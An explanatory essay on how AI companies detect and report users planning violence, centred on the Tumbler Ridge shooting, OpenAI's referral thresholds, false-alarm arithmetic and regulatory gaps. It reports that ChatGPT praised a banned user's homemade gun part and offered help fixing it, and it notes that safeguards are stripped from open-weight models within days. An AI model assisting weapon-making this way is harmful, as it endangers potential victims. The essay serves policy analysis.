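In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's descriptions of scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The Next Web (2026) reports that some recommended calling because they saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm, but that the company's leaders applied a higher threshold and decided against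 it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

Detection by the software and the reviewers had therefore worked, and the decision depended on the meaning of "imminent". The attack was eight months away, so on a literal reading the leaders may have applied their rule correctly. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the family of a badly wounded child alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had specific knowledge of "long-range planning". That allegation and the company's defence could both be true, because someone can be planning an attack that is not yet imminent. Many lone attackers reveal their intentions months or years in advance, so a rule that requires an imminent threat will miss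 many of them.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns. Officers who knew this might have taken a warning from OpenAI more seriously, or treated it as one more report about a troubled teenager.

OpenAI's second failure was that its system for recognising banned users who open new accounts missed her second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on material from her chat history. Between June 2025 and February 2026 she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms, as well as homemade explosives, suicide and fantasies about mass shootings. In the autumn, months after the ban, ChatGPT complimented her on a photograph of a gun part she had made, and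 later offered to help with a fault in the part.

These later conversations seem more alarming than imagined scenarios because they concerned a real object. Either the software missed them or it flagged them and nobody acted. If no reviewer read them, a better referral rule would have made no difference.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, referrals to local sources of help and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

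She also wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, applying them to recently banned accounts might have led OpenAI to refer Van Rootselaar in time. Other companies could do the same when they change their criteria, because checking a few hundred old cases takes little work compared with monitoring every new conversation.

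### How Canada responded

Ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa before the letter arrived and left the meeting disappointed. The justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed quickly. After reading the letter, AI minister Evan Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He then met Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, writes CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. The clinic objects that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

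Courts may settle part of this first. In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman under California law for failing to warn the police. According to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company, and every claim in the case is untested. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the attacker. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

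OpenAI had a referral process and chose not to use it, although its promise of direct contacts suggests that the route to Canadian police was poor. Michael Varga, a former counter-terrorism officer who now sells a detection system, therefore overstates the problem when he argues in HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* that no mechanism existed for turning OpenAI's detection into police action. More usefully, he suggests that people who assess potentially violent individuals should routinely ask which chatbots those individuals use, how often and what about. This could work even when a company has noticed nothing.

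### Why most alarms are false

The warning signs in one person's account look obvious after an attack, but reviewers have to find them beforehand, among the conversations of a vast number of people who will never hurt anyone.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, 120 of whom are planning attacks. Its software flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, which is far better than any real system is likely to do. It would flag about 119 plotters and 120,000 people who are not planning attacks, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

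Now suppose that human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 95% of the true ones.

| Stage | Plotters | Other users | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 119 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Kept after human review | 113 | 1,200 | 1 in 12 |

Reviewing flags before referral greatly reduces the workload for police. If each referral takes 20 hours to investigate, passing on every flag would take about 2.4 million hours of police time, or a year's work for some 1,400 officers. Passing on only the cases that remain after review would take about 15 officers. The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, because a reviewer has to read the conversations of all 120,000 innocent people to clear them.

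The company could raise its threshold further. Suppose a stricter rule cuts the referrals of innocent people from 1,200 to 120, but the company then reports only 60 of the 113 plotters. One referral in three would be correct, and the police would probably take each one more seriously. But the company would have read the other 53 plotters' conversations without telling the police, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

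Real reviewing is likely to be harder than this. A reviewer who reads 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one may come to expect the next to be harmless. The example also applies the 0.01% error rate only once to each person. If that rate applied separately to each of 100 conversations per user, the software would wrongly flag about 12 million people. But real plotters may return to the subject many times, which gives the company more chances to notice them.

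Other technology companies make the same argument about volume. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry the authorities would be overwhelmed if the company referred all the hate speech it removes. He is probably right, but a hateful comment is much weaker evidence of a planned attack than a week of questions about one building, so his argument does not justify a company reporting as little as it does now.

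### What the referral figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If it had 1.2 billion users, that would be about one referral for every six million users. The company claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots".

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, explains why the figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not give a total for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved, say how many referrals led to arrests, or separate threats against particular people from wider plots. Head Topics describes all 200 as concerning credible and imminent attack planning, but they were not necessarily terrorist plots, and the two cases OpenAI cited in support were of a different kind.

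One case concerned a farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accuse of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man denies guilt through his lawyer. The other was a cyberstalking case in Florida. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian report from bzh.life, appears to describe the same case. According to the report, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. The software flagged his messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted local investigators.

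In the Florida case the process worked, though not especially fast. Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës* reports that the man began discussing the break-up in March and that the FBI handed over two months of conversations in May. An officer judged that the conversations showed a pattern of planning, not just emotional outbursts. The man pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. The chats were not the only warning, since he had also allegedly harassed his former girlfriend directly.

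Readers can learn little about the 200 referrals from either case, because both detentions came before the quarter began. The Florida arrest was in May, and the Brazilian was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so police must have detained him in June.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referrals by country, the number of bans or error rates. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police found to be justified, but OpenAI can calculate this only if police tell it what they found.

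### The case against reporting more

Broad reporting would bring many innocent people to the attention of the police. Novelists write about massacres, students research past attacks, and angry people say things they do not mean. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are tormented by violent thoughts they have no wish to act on. If they learn that describing these thoughts could lead to a police visit, they may stop looking for help. The visit can also be dangerous when armed officers arrive expecting a killer and find somebody in a mental-health crisis.

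Broad reporting would also change the relationship between citizens and the state. Police in most democracies need legal authority to search someone's private papers, but a company that reads everyone's conversations and reports whatever seems suspicious would give them much of the same information without a judge considering each case. The problem is worse in countries where the government treats dissent as extremism. A company that agrees to report "extremists" everywhere would have to decide which governments' claims of extremism to believe.

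Police may also see only part of the evidence. In the Brazilian case, the farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI supplied the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A fair investigation needs both, because the replies might show that the chatbot encouraged him, that he was using it to write fiction, or that he ignored repeated attempts to calm him down.

These objections are strong against reporting every flag, but weaker against reporting a few serious cases after careful review. Therapists already work under a similar compromise. In California, they keep patients' confidences but must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist usually knows the patient, while a company may have only an email address and some text. That is a reason to require careful review, publish error rates and let users challenge mistakes.

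OpenAI's revised criteria seem better than its old ones because they depend less on a plotter spelling out the details. The company still asks whether violence is imminent, a test poorly suited to someone who prepares slowly. It could sensibly add an intermediate response for worrying but uncertain cases, such as contacting a local threat-assessment team that includes health workers. This response would need its own safeguards, since an unfounded report to a health worker can also do harm.

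### Models that no company monitors

None of these steps applies to an open-weight model running on a plotter's own computer, and people can remove its safeguards. According to Head Topics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*, Tech Against Terrorism found that this now happens within three days of the release of the latest powerful models, down from more than three weeks in 2024. The group also counted nearly 30,000 free copies without safeguards on Hugging Face, but the count does not show how capable they are or how many people use them for harm.

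The organisation proposes an independent international testing system to check which models meet safety standards. It also wants Hugging Face to do more to exclude unsafe models. Australia's online safety regulator, Julie Inman Grant, supports the second proposal.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark rewards refusals, so an unaltered model's high score is little guide to what a plotter could get from a copy altered to stop refusing. Testers should remove an open-weight model's refusals first, then measure how much it adds to what people can already find or download. The result would then depend on the model's capability rather than on how often the original version refuses.

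Imposing duties on hosting sites would have a more limited effect. A site could remove model copies advertised as refusing nothing, but this would deter only casual users. Sites would also need to distinguish these copies from ones that researchers use to study safety, and the two may be technically identical.

Some altered models run as commercial services, like the one operated by the self-described Nazi. He controls the service and could monitor it, so rules for hosted models could apply to him. He does not want to cooperate, but he may depend on a payment company and a data centre that do.

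Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face defends open models because they have many legitimate uses in research. He wants more pressure on AI developers to leave terrorist material out of their training data. This would preserve open access, and developers can leave out attack manuals much more easily than chemistry textbooks. It would do less to prevent advice on reconnaissance or avoiding detection, which a model can put together from ordinary knowledge.

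Defenders of open models can accept that terrorists could use them and still argue that research, privacy and independence from a few large companies matter more than the security gained by restricting models that would soon be available elsewhere. That argument is strong for a model that adds little to existing ones, but much weaker for the first open model that gives novices substantial new help.

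### Who is responsible

Nobody has overall responsibility for terrorist misuse of chatbots. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compares the main company and government arrangements. Heath consults for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that turns safety tests into governance advice, so he may benefit if governments and companies do more of this testing. His comparison is still useful because readers can check it against published documents.

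The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism and violent extremism as a separate risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. All three companies instead forbid terrorist use in their usage policies. This matters because a framework can delay a model's release, while a usage policy mainly determines what happens to users the company catches.

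Governments have followed similar categories:

- In the European Union, the code of practice under the AI Act covers CBRNE weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but does not list terrorism separately. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models and seek large fines.
- In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove terrorist content.
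- In the United States, the government's voluntary AI risk framework does not mention terrorism. A proposed law would require annual intelligence assessments of terrorists' use of AI for six years, but would not oblige developers to test or change anything.
- Canada has threatened legislation, but its rules do not specify when an AI company must report a dangerous user, which is the gap that CIPPIC identified.

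The EU's terrorist-content rules, which were designed for publicly visible videos and posts, give platforms one hour to remove material after an order from the authorities. A chatbot's private answer to one person may never appear anywhere else, in which case officials cannot find it and order the company to remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant because it requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens life, but it is less clear how that duty applies to a chatbot.

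American states are also trying to make companies liable. Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Liability would give companies a reason to improve safeguards before regulators write detailed rules. It might also encourage them to report far too many users, since a needless referral would cost them much less than a lawsuit over a missed attack.

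Technology companies coordinate through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which nearly all the main AI developers or their parent companies have joined. Its best-known tool is a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, that lets one platform recognise a terrorist video another has already found. Hash matching doesn't work for chatbot conversations, because every conversation is different. GIFCT members' safety teams also meet to compare threats and practices (GIFCT, 2025).

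Heath wants companies and governments to build a shared system, possibly within GIFCT, for collecting patterns of terrorist misuse of AI and methods of getting around safeguards. This could help one company recognise a tactic that another had already seen. Sharing the names of banned users would be more powerful, because it could stop a plotter from moving to a competitor, but also more dangerous, because a person banned by mistake would be shut out of other services too.

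Governments also need to share information with companies, as War on the Rocks argues, because intelligence agencies know about threats that developers cannot see. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre could help with this in Britain, but its announced role is to assess threats, not to test models or decide what companies must report.

### Does terrorism fall between the categories?

Heath is right that terrorism has no clear place in the main frameworks. Companies test for extremism to some extent, as he acknowledges. They also ban violent users under general rules, and OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar without having to classify her as a terrorist. Heath also cites two academic tests that came before Tech Against Terrorism's. A 2024 study from West Point, the US military academy, analysed 2,250 requests across five platforms, and a 2025 benchmark called XGuard used 3,840 prompts.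 Safeguards often failed in both, but neither became a regular test.

A separate terrorism category could lead companies to miss some people who are planning attacks. The Southport murderer had been referred three times to Prevent, the British programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. A government review later found that officials had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology. A company that reserved its most careful review for recognisable extremists could make the same mistake with a teenager obsessed with massacres in general. For monitoring and referrals, it makes more sense to look for planned violence, whatever the motive.

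The gap matters more when developers decide whether to release a model. Their frameworks set thresholds for catastrophes, so a model that slightly improved thousands of people's ability to carry out ordinary attacks might not reach any of them. A company that hosts its model can still watch for those people and ban them, but if it releases the weights, the release decision is its last chance to take them into account.
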